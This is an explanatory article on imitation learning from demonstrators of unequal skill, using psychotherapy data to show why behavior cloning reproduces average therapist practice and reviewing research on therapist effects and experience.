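# Imitation learning from demonstrators of unequal skill when outcomes are late and noisy

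## What does it mean to learn from demonstrators of unequal skill?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it, instead of from hand-written rules or its own trial and error. It goes back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a driving system that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Its uses now include robotics, video games, medical treatment decisions and dialogue, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025). A demonstrator is a person or program whose recorded behavior serves as training data. Most of the literature calls demonstrators "experts", but large collections of human behavior rarely come from people who are all good at the task. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of data from electric cars,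 whose drivers vary widely in skill.

The same difficulty is worse in psychotherapy. *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (Reed and Clarke, 2026) describes how the mental health company SonderMind fine-tunes a language model on sessions from its network of clinicians, after removing personal details and reducing the sessions to the techniques used and the structure of the exchange. A network that covers millions of sessions presumably includes both weak and strong therapists, and nobody can simply label them by reading transcripts. Some therapists consistently get better results than others, but it is unclear what they do differently, as *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* notes in its review of earlier research.

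### The running example

Suppose a clinic employs *m* therapists, numbered *i* = 1 to *m*, who each treat many patients. For every patient, the clinic records the therapist's identity, a transcript of what both people said, and the patient's scores on a symptom questionnaire. The questionnaire might be the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression and a total score from 0 to 27, where higher is worse.

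Some psychotherapy datasets link therapists' sessions to client outcomes. The study *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* used 2,974 sessions from a university counseling center, with 48 therapists, 610 clients and routine symptom scores. This is about 13 clients per therapist, which is few for judging a therapist's skill. Other datasets are less complete. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, analyzed a commercial archive of therapy transcripts that doesn't identify the therapists, so researchers can't use it to compare them.

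The standard vocabulary comes from the theory of sequential decisions. In the table, *t* indexes the therapist's turns and *T* is the last turn.

| Term | Meaning | In therapy |
|---|---|---|
| State, *s<sub>t</sub>* | The situation in which the demonstrator acts | Everything said so far, plus the questionnaire scores to date |
| Action, *a<sub>t</sub>* | What the demonstrator does next | The therapist's next reply |
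| Policy, *π*(*a* given *s*) | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | After "I couldn't get up on Monday," a question 60% of the time, reassurance 30%, something else 10% |
| Episode | One complete case from start to finish | One patient's course of therapy |
| Outcome, *Y* | The measured result of an episode | A fall from 17 to 11 on the PHQ-9, so *Y* = 6 |
| Value function, *V*(*s*) or *Q*(*s*, *a*) | The outcome to expect from a state, or from an action taken in it | In session five this patient is on course for a fall of 5.0 points; if the therapist now proposes an activity diary, 5.3 |
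| Advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) | How much better an action is expected to turn out than the policy's usual behavior in the same state | The diary is worth 0.3 points |

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state these definitions in general form in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, with a reward at every step and a value function that adds up the rewards still to come. Therapy as described here is the special case in which every reward is zero except the last, which is *Y*. The overall quality of a policy, *J*(*π*), is then the average outcome patients would have if treated under that policy.

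The value *V*(*s*) always depends on a policy, because it is the expected outcome if treatment continues in a particular way. Asking a patient to describe a traumatic memory may have a positive advantage for a therapist who knows how to handle the next twenty minutes and a negative one for a therapist who does not. So a list of "good things to say" taken from the best therapists may not work as well for others.

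The recorded state also leaves out some of what the demonstrator observed. A transcript of a therapy session, for example, omits the patient's facial expressions and pauses. Some variation between therapists that looks arbitrary may therefore be a sensible response to something missing from the record.

### What behavior cloning maximizes

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the record as a set of questions with known answers (in this state, what did the demonstrator do?) and trains a policy to predict the answers. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the usual objective as a loss to minimize. Turned round into something to maximize, over *N* recorded pairs of state and action, it reads:

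$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The objective is to choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. Fine-tuning a language model to predict therapists' replies in transcripts applies this objective to one word fragment at a time.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the formula from maximum likelihood, the method of picking the model under which the data are most probable. The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of the opening state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on the policy. The other terms, including those for how patients respond to what therapists say, are constants and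 drop out of the maximization.

Cloning does not use the outcome *Y*, so it would return the same policy if the clinic shuffled its final outcome scores among patients at random. It gives a reply from a course of therapy that ended in recovery the same weight as a reply from one that ended in relapse. Questionnaires that the therapist saw earlier in treatment belong to the state, not to *Y*.

A therapist's influence on the clone depends on how many of their replies were recorded. Each reply has equal weight, so a therapist with three times the caseload has about three times the influence. Long courses of therapy also outweigh short ones, whatever the reason for their length. Neither caseload nor course length necessarily reflects skill.

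In their theory of cloning, Foster and colleagues measure a clone by how far its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's, and they stress that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and "not assumed to be optimal." A clone can therefore score perfectly on this measure by faithfully copying mediocre work. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation learners in general are not usually designed to outperform their source, though they also cover methods that try to.

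### Three different targets

When someone proposes to train a model on "expert therapists," the proposal could mean any of three things, and they can lie far apart.

The average demonstrator is the pooled behavior of everyone in the record. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mixture in which the probability of an action in each situation is the mean of the probabilities that the demonstrators give it. This mixture may not match any actual person's behavior. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as trained to mimic a group rather than a person. The best demonstrator is the therapist whose policy has the highest expected outcome, max<sub>*i*</sub> *J*(*π<sub>i</sub>*), when all therapists face the same mix of patients. The best achievable behavior is the policy with the highest expected outcome of any, whether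 or not a therapist has followed it.

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have panic attacks and half are grieving. Therapist A's panic patients improve by 8 points on average and A's grieving patients by 4. For therapist B, the averages are 3 and 7. Over the whole caseload, A averages 6 points and B averages 5. A model that picked one of the two therapists at random for each patient, and copied that therapist throughout, would average 5.5. Copying only A, the best demonstrator, would give 6. A model that treated panic as A does and grief as B does would average 7.5 using only what is already in the record. The best achievable behavior is at least that good, and could be better if there is a treatment that neither therapist uses.

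The notation is also confusing, because papers use *π*\* for different policies. Foster and colleagues use it for the demonstrator's policy, however good or bad, while Pan and colleagues use it for the optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward. Pan and colleagues define a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that any given recorded action came from the optimal policy. In one of their test settings, every demonstrator's expertise is between 0.05 and 0.15, so even the most skilled follows the optimal policy in at most about one step in seven, and a perfect copy of that demonstrator would perform poorly.

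Which target matters depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "transcendence" for a model that beats the best of its demonstrators, and they prove that a clone which fits the pooled data exactly cannot do so in their basic setting. For a patient who would otherwise see whichever therapist had a free slot, a model somewhere between the average and the best would already be a gain. (This assumes that a given reply does as much good coming from a model as from a person, which is a separate question.)

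The distinction also affects how to read progress reports. Reed and Clarke say that SonderMind's fine-tuned model moves measurably toward the behavior of human clinicians in guided discovery, pacing and interpersonal effectiveness. Another AI model judged this from conversations between the fine-tuned model and a simulated user. The result is evidence that the model behaves more like clinicians, but it does not establish that patients would do better with it than with an average clinician.

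### Ways to aim above the average

The methods for doing better than the average demonstrator differ mainly in which parts of the clinic's record they use.

Two of these methods need no outcomes. Sharpening uses low-temperature sampling to make the finished clone choose its most probable action more often than that action occurs in the training data. The model then tends to respond as most therapists would and drops mistakes that only one or two of them make. Skill inference estimates expertise from the behavior itself. Pan and colleagues, for instance, train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then use it to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is and which actions are skilled.

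The other methods use *Y*. Filtered cloning clones only the episodes or demonstrators with the best outcomes. Outcome-weighted cloning keeps the whole record but multiplies each term in the cloning objective by a weight that rises with the outcome. The most ambitious methods learn either a value function or a reward model, which scores behavior as a substitute for the true outcome, and then train the policy to do well according to that estimate. This is called offline reinforcement learning when it uses only recorded actions and outcomes, without trying new actions on patients.

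When a model is trained against a score, the result depends on how well the score captures what matters. In TherapyGym, a Stanford project that trains a therapy model with rewards, safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20 when the reward included a penalty for them, but rose without the penalty.

### Noise and delay

Outcomes in therapy are hard to learn from because they are noisy and delayed, two problems that are often confused. An outcome is noisy because it depends on much besides the clinician, such as how ill the patient was at the start, whether they lost a job in week six, and what mood they were in when they filled in the questionnaire. It is delayed in that it comes after many decisions.

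Lateness and noise can occur separately. A doctor who gives a drug and reads the patient's blood pressure a few minutes later gets a quick but noisy result, because blood pressure varies for many reasons. Chess has no element of chance, but the result arrives only after dozens of moves, and a player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 15. Outcomes in therapy are both late and noisy, while a robot that tries to pick up a cup has little of either problem.

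*Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* reports that therapists varied substantially in the interventions they used and the topics they covered. These features of the conversation had a multiple correlation of 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in their depression scores, which is a little under 2% of the variance. Therapists may contribute more than this, because the measured categories may miss what matters, such as timing. Still, the result suggests that any particular technique is only weakly associated with the final score.

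A model can predict symptoms well without having found that trace. *Machine learning based prediction of client distress from session recordings* (Kuo, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) used 2,630 sessions with 56 therapists to predict clients' symptoms at one session from the recording of the session before, and reached a rank correlation of 0.32. But a client who sounds desperate this week will probably still have a high symptom score next week, whoever the therapist is. Predicting that score takes information about the value of the state. Improving a policy requires the advantage of the action, which is much smaller.

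Delay makes that quantity harder to find. Chen and colleagues counted about 151 speaking turns in an average session, therapist and client together. At that rate, the therapist replies some 900 times over twelve sessions, and the final score is a single number for all of those replies. One of them, the activity diary, is worth 0.3 points. If changes in the final score have a standard deviation of 6 points across patients, even a randomized comparison of patients with and without the diary would need roughly 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

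Outcomes also arrive late, so a clinic that changes its policy in January may not know until spring whether the change helped. Adding patients averages out noise but doesn't shorten the wait. A surrogate, which is an earlier measurement used in place of the final outcome, does shorten it, but a patient who feels better after the second session has not necessarily recovered.

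## How much do therapists differ, and does experience improve them?

Copying a clinic's best therapists can help patients only to the extent that those therapists really get better results than their colleagues. In 1974, a researcher named Ricks compared two therapists who had treated disturbed adolescents. Four of the first therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the second's 13. The adolescents had nicknamed the first therapist "supershrink" (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019, *A systematic review of therapist effects*). But two therapists and 28 patients are too few to separate skill from luck, or from differences in the patients each therapist received.

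### How researchers measure the difference

Later researchers pooled many therapists and fitted a statistical model in which each patient's outcome has three parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

For patient *j* of therapist *i*, *μ* is the average outcome over everyone, *u<sub>i</sub>* is how much better or worse than average this therapist's patients tend to do, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever else made the case turn out as it did. The therapist effect is the variance of *u* as a share of the total:

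$$\text{therapist effect} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation, because it equals the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who see the same therapist. An effect of 5% means that 5% of the variance in outcomes is between therapists and 95% is among patients of the same therapist. The 95% includes variation in how well a therapist treats different patients, which is part of *e* because *u* includes only what stays constant across a caseload.

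### Estimates, and why they disagree

The usual estimate is that differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating variability in outcomes attributable to therapists*, found about that much among 6,146 patients of some 581 therapists in managed care, after adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start. Johns and colleagues found the same weighted average across 20 studies published between 2012 and 2016, but the individual studies ranged from 0.2% to 29%.

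Several large or recent datasets give much less than 5%. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) found about 1% at an American university counseling center. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) found 1.5% for anxiety and 1.4% for depression among 8,145 clients of 44 therapists at MindSpot, an Australian online clinic.

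At MindSpot, depression scores fell by 42.9% among the best therapist's clients and by 39.4% among the worst therapist's. For a client starting at the average PHQ-9 score of 12.1, that is a difference of roughly 0.4 points. The true difference may be somewhat wider, because the statistical model pulls each therapist's figure toward the average. It may also be close to zero. Clients skipped many weekly questionnaires, leaving 29% of the data missing, which the researchers filled in with statistical estimates. When they reran the analysis without those estimates, therapists no longer differed significantly in how fast their clients' anxiety fell, and the depression model could not detect a difference.

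Studies probably disagree partly because their patients differ. Therapists seem to matter more when the patient is more severely ill, and in the review by Johns and colleagues, the therapist effect averaged only 2.4% in university counseling centers, which see few of the most severe cases. The amount of therapy may matter too. Johns and colleagues cite an analysis that found a therapist effect of 2% for patients who had two sessions and 40% for those who had 20 or more. The second number is hard to interpret, because patients who stay for 20 sessions are a selected group and the therapist influences who stays. Still, the pattern fits the low figure from MindSpot, where clients work through five standard online lessons and the therapist spends a little under two hours on each client.

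Clinical trials ought to show smaller differences between therapists than routine care, since the people who run trials train therapists to follow a manual and supervise them closely. A 2013 review by Baldwin and Imel found this pattern, with therapist effects of about 3% in 29 trials and 7% in 17 studies of ordinary practice. Johns and colleagues found the opposite, 8.2% in trials and 5% in practice, but they had only three trials, which ranged from 1% to 29%. Barkham, Saxon, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*, started with one trial's data and widened the sample in steps to include every patient of the organization that hosted the trial. The therapist effect was not significant in the trial but became significant in the wider data. This doesn't prove that the trial had made its therapists more alike, because a larger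 sample makes any difference easier to detect.

Many of the estimates are also imprecise. Half of the studies in the 2013 review had nine therapists or fewer. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites* (2025) analyzed a chronic depression trial with 79 therapists but only about three patients per therapist. Its estimate was 1.1%, with an interval from 0% to 8.1%, which is compatible with almost every other estimate in this literature.

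Case mix, meaning differences between therapists in the kind and severity of patients they see, may also affect these estimates. The counseling center and MindSpot both gave new patients to whichever therapist had room, so a therapist there was unlikely to look good by attracting easy cases. Where patients arrive by referral or by choice, some of the apparent therapist effect may be case mix that the statistical controls miss. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) reports a therapist effect of 5.8% after controlling for case mix, but the controls cover only what the clinic recorded about its patients. The typical 5% could therefore be too high. However, the two clinics with near-random assignment also had mild cases or highly standardized treatment, either of which could shrink a real difference.

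### What copying the best would be worth

The therapist effect is a share of variance, which is in squared units, so its square root is a better guide to how much patients would gain. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, a therapist one standard deviation (SD) better than average improves a patient's expected outcome by √0.05, or about 0.22 SD of outcome. If they account for 1%, the gain is 0.10 SD.

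The table applies this to the running example, where changes in the final PHQ-9 score have an SD of 6 points. The last column assumes a clinic with ten therapists whose true results follow a bell curve, so the best is on average 1.54 SD above the mean.

| Therapist effect | Gain from a therapist 1 SD above average, in SDs of outcome | The same gain in PHQ-9 points | Gain from the best of ten therapists, in PHQ-9 points |
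|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.5% | 0.12 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2.4% | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 8.2% | 0.29 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

These figures are the gain if a clinic knows which therapist is best and its model copies that therapist perfectly. In practice, clinics have to estimate who is best from noisy results, which takes many more patients per therapist than most clinics have.

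Goldberg and colleagues measured outcomes at the counseling center with the OQ-45, a questionnaire of 45 items about distress, relationships and daily functioning. The average patient improved by 17 points. The SD between therapists is about 2 points, so with a perfect copy of a therapist one SD above the mean, the average patient would improve by about 19 points instead of 17.

Whether therapists have "widely varying skill" depends on which therapists are compared. Johns and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Brown and others in which patients of the most effective therapists changed three times as much as patients of the least effective. A therapist effect of 5% can produce a ratio like that. If the average patient improves by 0.85 SD, as at the counseling center, then patients of a therapist two SDs above the mean improve by 1.30 SD on average, and patients of a therapist two SDs below improve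 by 0.40. But few therapists are at those extremes, and ranking therapists by observed results exaggerates the differences, because luck helps determine who comes first and last. If one patient sees an average therapist and another sees a therapist one SD better, the second patient will have the better outcome only about 56% of the time with a therapist effect of 5%, and 53% of the time with an effect of 1%.

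Therapists differ more in what they do than in what they achieve. The counseling study described in the previous section found large differences in the interventions therapists used, but only a weak connection between those interventions and the change in depression. A model trained on such transcripts would learn from therapists who work in very different ways, though most of that variation may make no difference to patients.

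The therapist effect is also an average over each therapist's whole caseload, so it can hide strengths that cancel out. In the invented clinic with panic and grief patients, therapists A and B had opposite strengths, but the therapist effect would reflect only the 1-point difference between their averages. Real therapists may have similar profiles. Coyne and colleagues write that research increasingly finds that a therapist's effectiveness depends on whom and what they treat. A small therapist effect therefore limits what a model can gain by copying the single best demonstrator, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could gain by combining the strengths of several.

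### Results over a therapist's career

If outcomes are too noisy for a clinic to tell which therapists are skilled, it could select by experience instead, training its model on therapists with 20 years in practice and leaving out beginners. Older studies gave this idea modest support, but most compared novices with veterans at one point in time, and the two groups differ in many ways besides experience.

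Goldberg and colleagues instead followed the same therapists over time. Their records covered 18 years, 170 therapists and 6,591 patients who began treatment with scores in the clinical range and attended at least three sessions. The average therapist contributed 4.7 years of data, and the longest-serving almost 18. About a fifth of the therapists started at the center as trainees and stayed on as licensed professionals.

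Therapy at the center was about as effective as in clinical trials, with patients improving by an average of 0.94 standard deviations (*d* = 0.94) from first to last questionnaire. But the improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). The researchers translate this into one fewer successful case a year for every 148 patients. After ten years, the decline would be about 2 points on the OQ-45, compared with an average improvement of 17 points. That is too small to worry a patient, but the confidence interval rules out therapists improving with experience on average.

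The decline persisted when the researchers controlled for patients' distress at intake, the length of treatment, the size of the therapist's caseload, and the therapist's age and earlier experience, and when they dropped therapists with less than a year of data. They did not control for calendar year, however, so a gradual change in the center or its students over those 18 years could still account for some of the decline.

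When the researchers fitted a separate trend line for each therapist, 67 of the 170 lines (39%) sloped upward. These slopes are too noisy to show how many therapists improved, because half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer. The most extreme slopes, −5.57 and +4.60 standard deviations per year, are implausibly large. The multilevel model, which allows for the noise, estimates that the SD of the true slopes is about 0.017 a year. If the true slopes follow a bell curve around −0.012, about 24% of therapists were improving, and a therapist whose slope was two SDs above the mean gained only 0.02 standard deviations a year.

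The one benefit of experience was that the odds of a patient quitting after one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year the therapist had been at the center. This may matter more than its size suggests, because Saxon and colleagues found that patients who didn't complete therapy improved about six points less on the PHQ-9, several times the gap between an average therapist and a good one.

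Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university outpatient clinic. *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?* reports essentially no link between experience and symptom change, response, remission or early termination. This confirms the lack of improvement, but not the decline or the gain in keeping patients. The study also found preliminary signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to reach the same result, which would be a real gain in skill for a clinic with a waiting list but would not show up in a comparison of final scores.

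One recent study, by contrast, found an association between more experience and better outcomes. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes in detail a 2026 paper by Zumbul and Kivlighan on 45 doctoral trainees and their 192 clients at an American university. The trainees practiced long-term psychodynamic therapy, about 60 sessions per client, and had weekly individual supervision with recordings of their sessions. Zumbul and Kivlighan measured experience in hours of supervised contact with clients instead of years, and measured clients' distress at every eighth session. More hours were associated with lower distress (*d* = 0.31), particularly for clients who had started out worse.

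Yet they did not find the expected stronger benefit for clients whom a trainee saw later. Chow concludes that the trainees had learned how to help particular clients but did not apply what they learned to the next one. However, a trainee's hours accumulate while the client's treatment goes on, and clients in treatment tend to improve anyway, so in an analysis within clients, ordinary recovery can easily look like an effect of the therapist's growing experience. It is hard to judge from Chow's account how far the study's statistics rule this out. An earlier study of 23 trainees by Hill and others, which Goldberg and colleagues cite, found better helping skills and better relationships with clients over training, but no improvement in symptoms.

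Doctors do not clearly improve with experience either. Choudhry and colleagues (2005) reviewed 62 studies of doctors' knowledge and quality of care, and in about half of them every measure got worse with more years in practice. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) found that older American patients in hospital were more likely to die within 30 days if their doctor was older, except where the doctor treated a large number of patients. However, age is not the same as experience, and older doctors also trained in a different era. *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* (2026), which covers 23,021 patients in a Danish osteoarthritis program, found that neither the number of patients a therapist had treated nor the time since certification predicted how patients did.

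### Where results did rise

Goldberg led a second study in 2016, *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, at a Canadian agency that was trying to improve. It covers seven years, 153 therapists and 5,128 patients. Staff used outcome data to discuss individual cases, especially those that were not progressing, and an outside consultant met with them for two hours a month. Staff also took up deliberate practice, working on specific weaknesses outside real sessions with a coach, immediate feedback and repetition. The agency's results improved over the period instead of declining, as Scott Miller, a co-author, stresses.

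The agency had no comparison group, so the rise could have come from something else that changed in those seven years. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (2024) describes a similar case at a British service. Managers first made changes aimed at improving patient outcomes, and practitioners then received individual feedback based on the principles of deliberate practice. Outcomes improved and the differences between practitioners narrowed. If both changes are typical when a service trains its staff successfully, a model that imitates all of the service's therapists will learn from better work on average, and it will gain less from imitating only the best ones.

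The evidence that deliberate practice alone improves therapists is thin. In *The role of deliberate practice*, Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015) found that the time therapists spent improving their skills predicted their clients' outcomes, while years of experience did not. But that analysis had only 17 therapists, and those who practiced more may have been better therapists to begin with. A pilot randomized trial, *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (2024), tested an eight-week course in which therapists gave each other feedback. Patients did not rate their relationship with these therapists any better afterward, and if anything the ratings fell slightly. Ordinary supervision doesn't seem to help either. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) describe a dataset of 6,521 clients, 175 therapists and 23 supervisors in which supervision did not contribute significantly to outcomes.

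### Why therapists stop improving

The standard explanation is that therapists have poor conditions for learning. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The environment must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Robin Hogarth similarly distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and the rules stay the same, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is late, missing or misleading and people can confidently draw the wrong lessons. Chow uses chess as an example of a kind environment and poker as an example of a wicked one, since a poker player can make a good decision and still lose the hand.

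Therapists, like poker players, get late and noisy feedback on their decisions. A therapist sees at once whether a remark makes the patient cry or relax, but not whether it will matter in three months. A patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up. The therapist also never sees how the same patient would have done after a different reply.

A rough calculation shows how little a therapist can learn from patients' final results. Suppose a new way of working improves outcomes by 0.22 SD, the difference between an average therapist and one who is one SD better among therapists. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, the therapist would need about 314 patients treated the old way and 314 treated the new way. At 60 new patients a year, that would take more than ten years, and most single techniques surely have smaller effects.

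Therapists' own impressions seem to give them misleading feedback. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had developed over their careers. They also cite research in which therapists overestimated their own effectiveness and failed to notice patients who were getting worse.

One difficulty for this explanation is that the therapists at Goldberg's counseling center had outcome data. Their patients filled in the OQ-45 before every session, and therapists could look up the scores in real time, but they still didn't improve. Goldberg and colleagues, following a 2014 paper by Tracey and others on expertise in psychotherapy, reply that such settings usually still lack the conditions for improvement. Therapists could use the scores as they saw fit, and nobody required them to analyze errors or rehearse alternatives. This seems right but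 incomplete. The scores can show that a patient is doing badly, but not which of the therapist's replies was the mistake. An algorithm that learns from the same scores has the same problem, though it can pool data from far more patients than one therapist will ever see.

Other researchers object to judging expertise by outcomes at all. Shanteau and Weiss argued in 2014 for looking at particular skills, and Oddli, Halvorsen and Rønnestad for looking at how therapists organize their knowledge and adapt to new situations. This is reasonable for understanding expertise but risky for choosing demonstrators. Goldberg and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to show that ratings of a therapist's competence predict how patients do. Such ratings also do not clearly rise with experience. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), therapists' competence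 scores in standardized role-plays had a correlation of −0.33 with their years of experience in cognitive behavioral therapy, though with only 29 therapists this was not significant.

A simpler explanation is that therapists have little room to improve. If the real differences between them account for only 1% or 2% of the variance in outcomes, then perhaps most therapists soon reach a level where the rest depends on the patient's own circumstances. That would explain both why therapists differ so little and why they don't improve much with experience. We cannot tell from the data whether this is true or whether much better therapy is possible but nobody has been in a position to discover it. This matters for machine learning because a system with more data and better feedback could go far beyond its demonstrators only if much better therapy is possible.

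### Looking for the skilled therapist by other signs

Some other trait might identify good therapists before their results are known. *Multimodal Assessments of Therapist Characteristics Are Largely Unrelated to Patient Outcomes* (2026), the most thorough search so far, tested 38 characteristics that theory or earlier findings had linked to outcomes. It covered 97 therapists in the United States and Canada and 6,152 patients. The researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance (preregistration), which makes it harder to search through many correlations and report only the lucky ones.

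Most of the 38 predicted neither how much patients' distress changed nor how fast. Most associations that did appear were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, or did not hold when the researchers varied the analysis. The most robust finding was that therapists with greater interpersonal ability, measured by a performance task instead of a self-description, were more likely to see their patients return after the first session. Like experience at the counseling center, this ability was linked to keeping patients but not to how much they improved.

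The researchers warn that therapists in their sample differed little in results, which left little for any characteristic to predict. Suppose the therapist effect were 1% and some trait had a true correlation of 0.3 with therapists' effectiveness. With about 63 patients per therapist, noise in the outcomes would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.19, and a study of 97 therapists would miss it more often than not, even before correcting for 38 tests. Useful markers of skill may well exist, but no one can yet name anything on a therapist's résumé that a clinic could use to choose whose sessions to copy, and a model trained only on senior staff would mainly learn their way of talking.

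## When does cloning reproduce average practice?

A clinic that cannot tell its good therapists from its poor ones will probably train its model on all of them. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *VILD* that standard imitation methods trained on demonstrators of mixed skill learn to average everyone's decisions and so perform at an average level. Under ideal conditions this is exactly true and can be proved in two steps. Real clones don't meet those conditions and often perform below that level.

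### A single decision

Suppose first that treatment consists of one reply, and that *m* therapists see equal numbers of the same kinds of patients. The pooled record then follows the mixture described earlier, which for an action *a* in state *s* is:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Written as a loss to minimize, the cloning objective is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions. If 60% of the recorded replies in some state are questions and 40% are reassurance, a policy that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.67. A policy that predicts 90/10 has a loss of 0.98, because it pays heavily for all the reassurance to which it gave little probability. In general, the expected loss in a state splits into two parts:

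$$-\sum_a \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) = H(\bar{\pi}) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the therapists' replies are and does not depend on *π*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the policy and the record and is zero only when they are the same. So with unlimited data, the policy with the lowest loss is the mixture itself.

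The remaining question is how well the mixture does. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected outcome after reply *a* in state *s*, a policy's expected outcome in that state is the sum of *π*(*a* given *s*) × *r*(*s*, *a*) over all replies. This is linear in the policy, so the outcome of an average of policies is the average of their outcomes:

$$J(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

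The first proposition of Zhang and colleagues is that an average can't exceed the largest number that went into it. This holds for any group of therapists.

### A whole course of therapy

Therapy takes hundreds of replies, and each one affects the situations that come later, so the result may not hold there. If a model imitated a randomly chosen therapist in each reply, it would produce a mix of replies that no patient in the record received, and the individual therapists' outcomes would be weak evidence of how well that mix worked.

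An exact clone avoids the patchwork because its state includes the whole conversation so far. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be therapist *i*'s share of the recorded episodes, and let *d<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) be the probability that one of that therapist's episodes reaches state *s*. The replies recorded in state *s* come mostly from the therapists who get there most often, so the policy that fits them best is a weighted mixture:

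$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, d_i(s) \, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i w_i \, d_i(s)}$$

Now follow the clone from the start of treatment. New patients arrive in the same opening states as the patients in the record. Suppose that at turn *t* the clone reaches each state as often as the pooled record does, which is the denominator of the formula. Multiplying this by the clone's probability of action *a* leaves the numerator, which is how often the record contains that state and that action together. Patients respond to the same words in the same way, so the clone also reaches each state at turn *t* + 1 as often as the record does. The argument repeats until the last turn. The clone therefore produces every possible course of therapy exactly as often as the pooled record, and its expected outcome is

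$$J(\hat{\pi}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, J(\pi_i)$$

The weights are shares of episodes, even though the cloning loss has a term for each reply. A long course of therapy adds more terms to the loss, but its extra replies only determine what an exact clone does late in treatment. In a model too small to fit all the data, long courses would have more influence than short ones.

If the clinic doesn't assign patients at random, the clone matches the average of the recorded outcomes, provided that the record contains whatever determined which therapist each patient saw. That average can be higher than any one therapist would achieve with the whole caseload. In the earlier example, if the clinic had sent every panic patient to therapist A and every grieving patient to therapist B, matching each therapist with the patients they treat better, the clone would average 7.5 points, against 6 for A alone.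 That gain comes from the clinic's knowledge of its therapists, which cloning only preserves. If the clinic had reversed the assignments, the clone would average 3.5. Zhang and colleagues' proposition doesn't cover such cases because, as they note, it assumes a demonstrator picked uniformly at random for each situation.

### Three therapists, and a model that guesses which one it is

Suppose three therapists treat similar patients and succeed with 70%, 50% and 30% of them. If they have equal caseloads, the clone succeeds with 50%. If the weakest therapist treats half of the patients, the middle one 30% and the best 20%, the clone's success rate drops to 44%. It reaches 70% only if every recorded episode comes from the best therapist.

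A language model does not escape this by inferring from a conversation whose style it is continuing, because the formula for the clone already includes that inference. The formula weights each therapist in a state by the probability that this therapist produced the conversation so far. There is some evidence for such inference. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the internal representations of a model trained on chess games, the map reflected who the players were as well as who was ahead.

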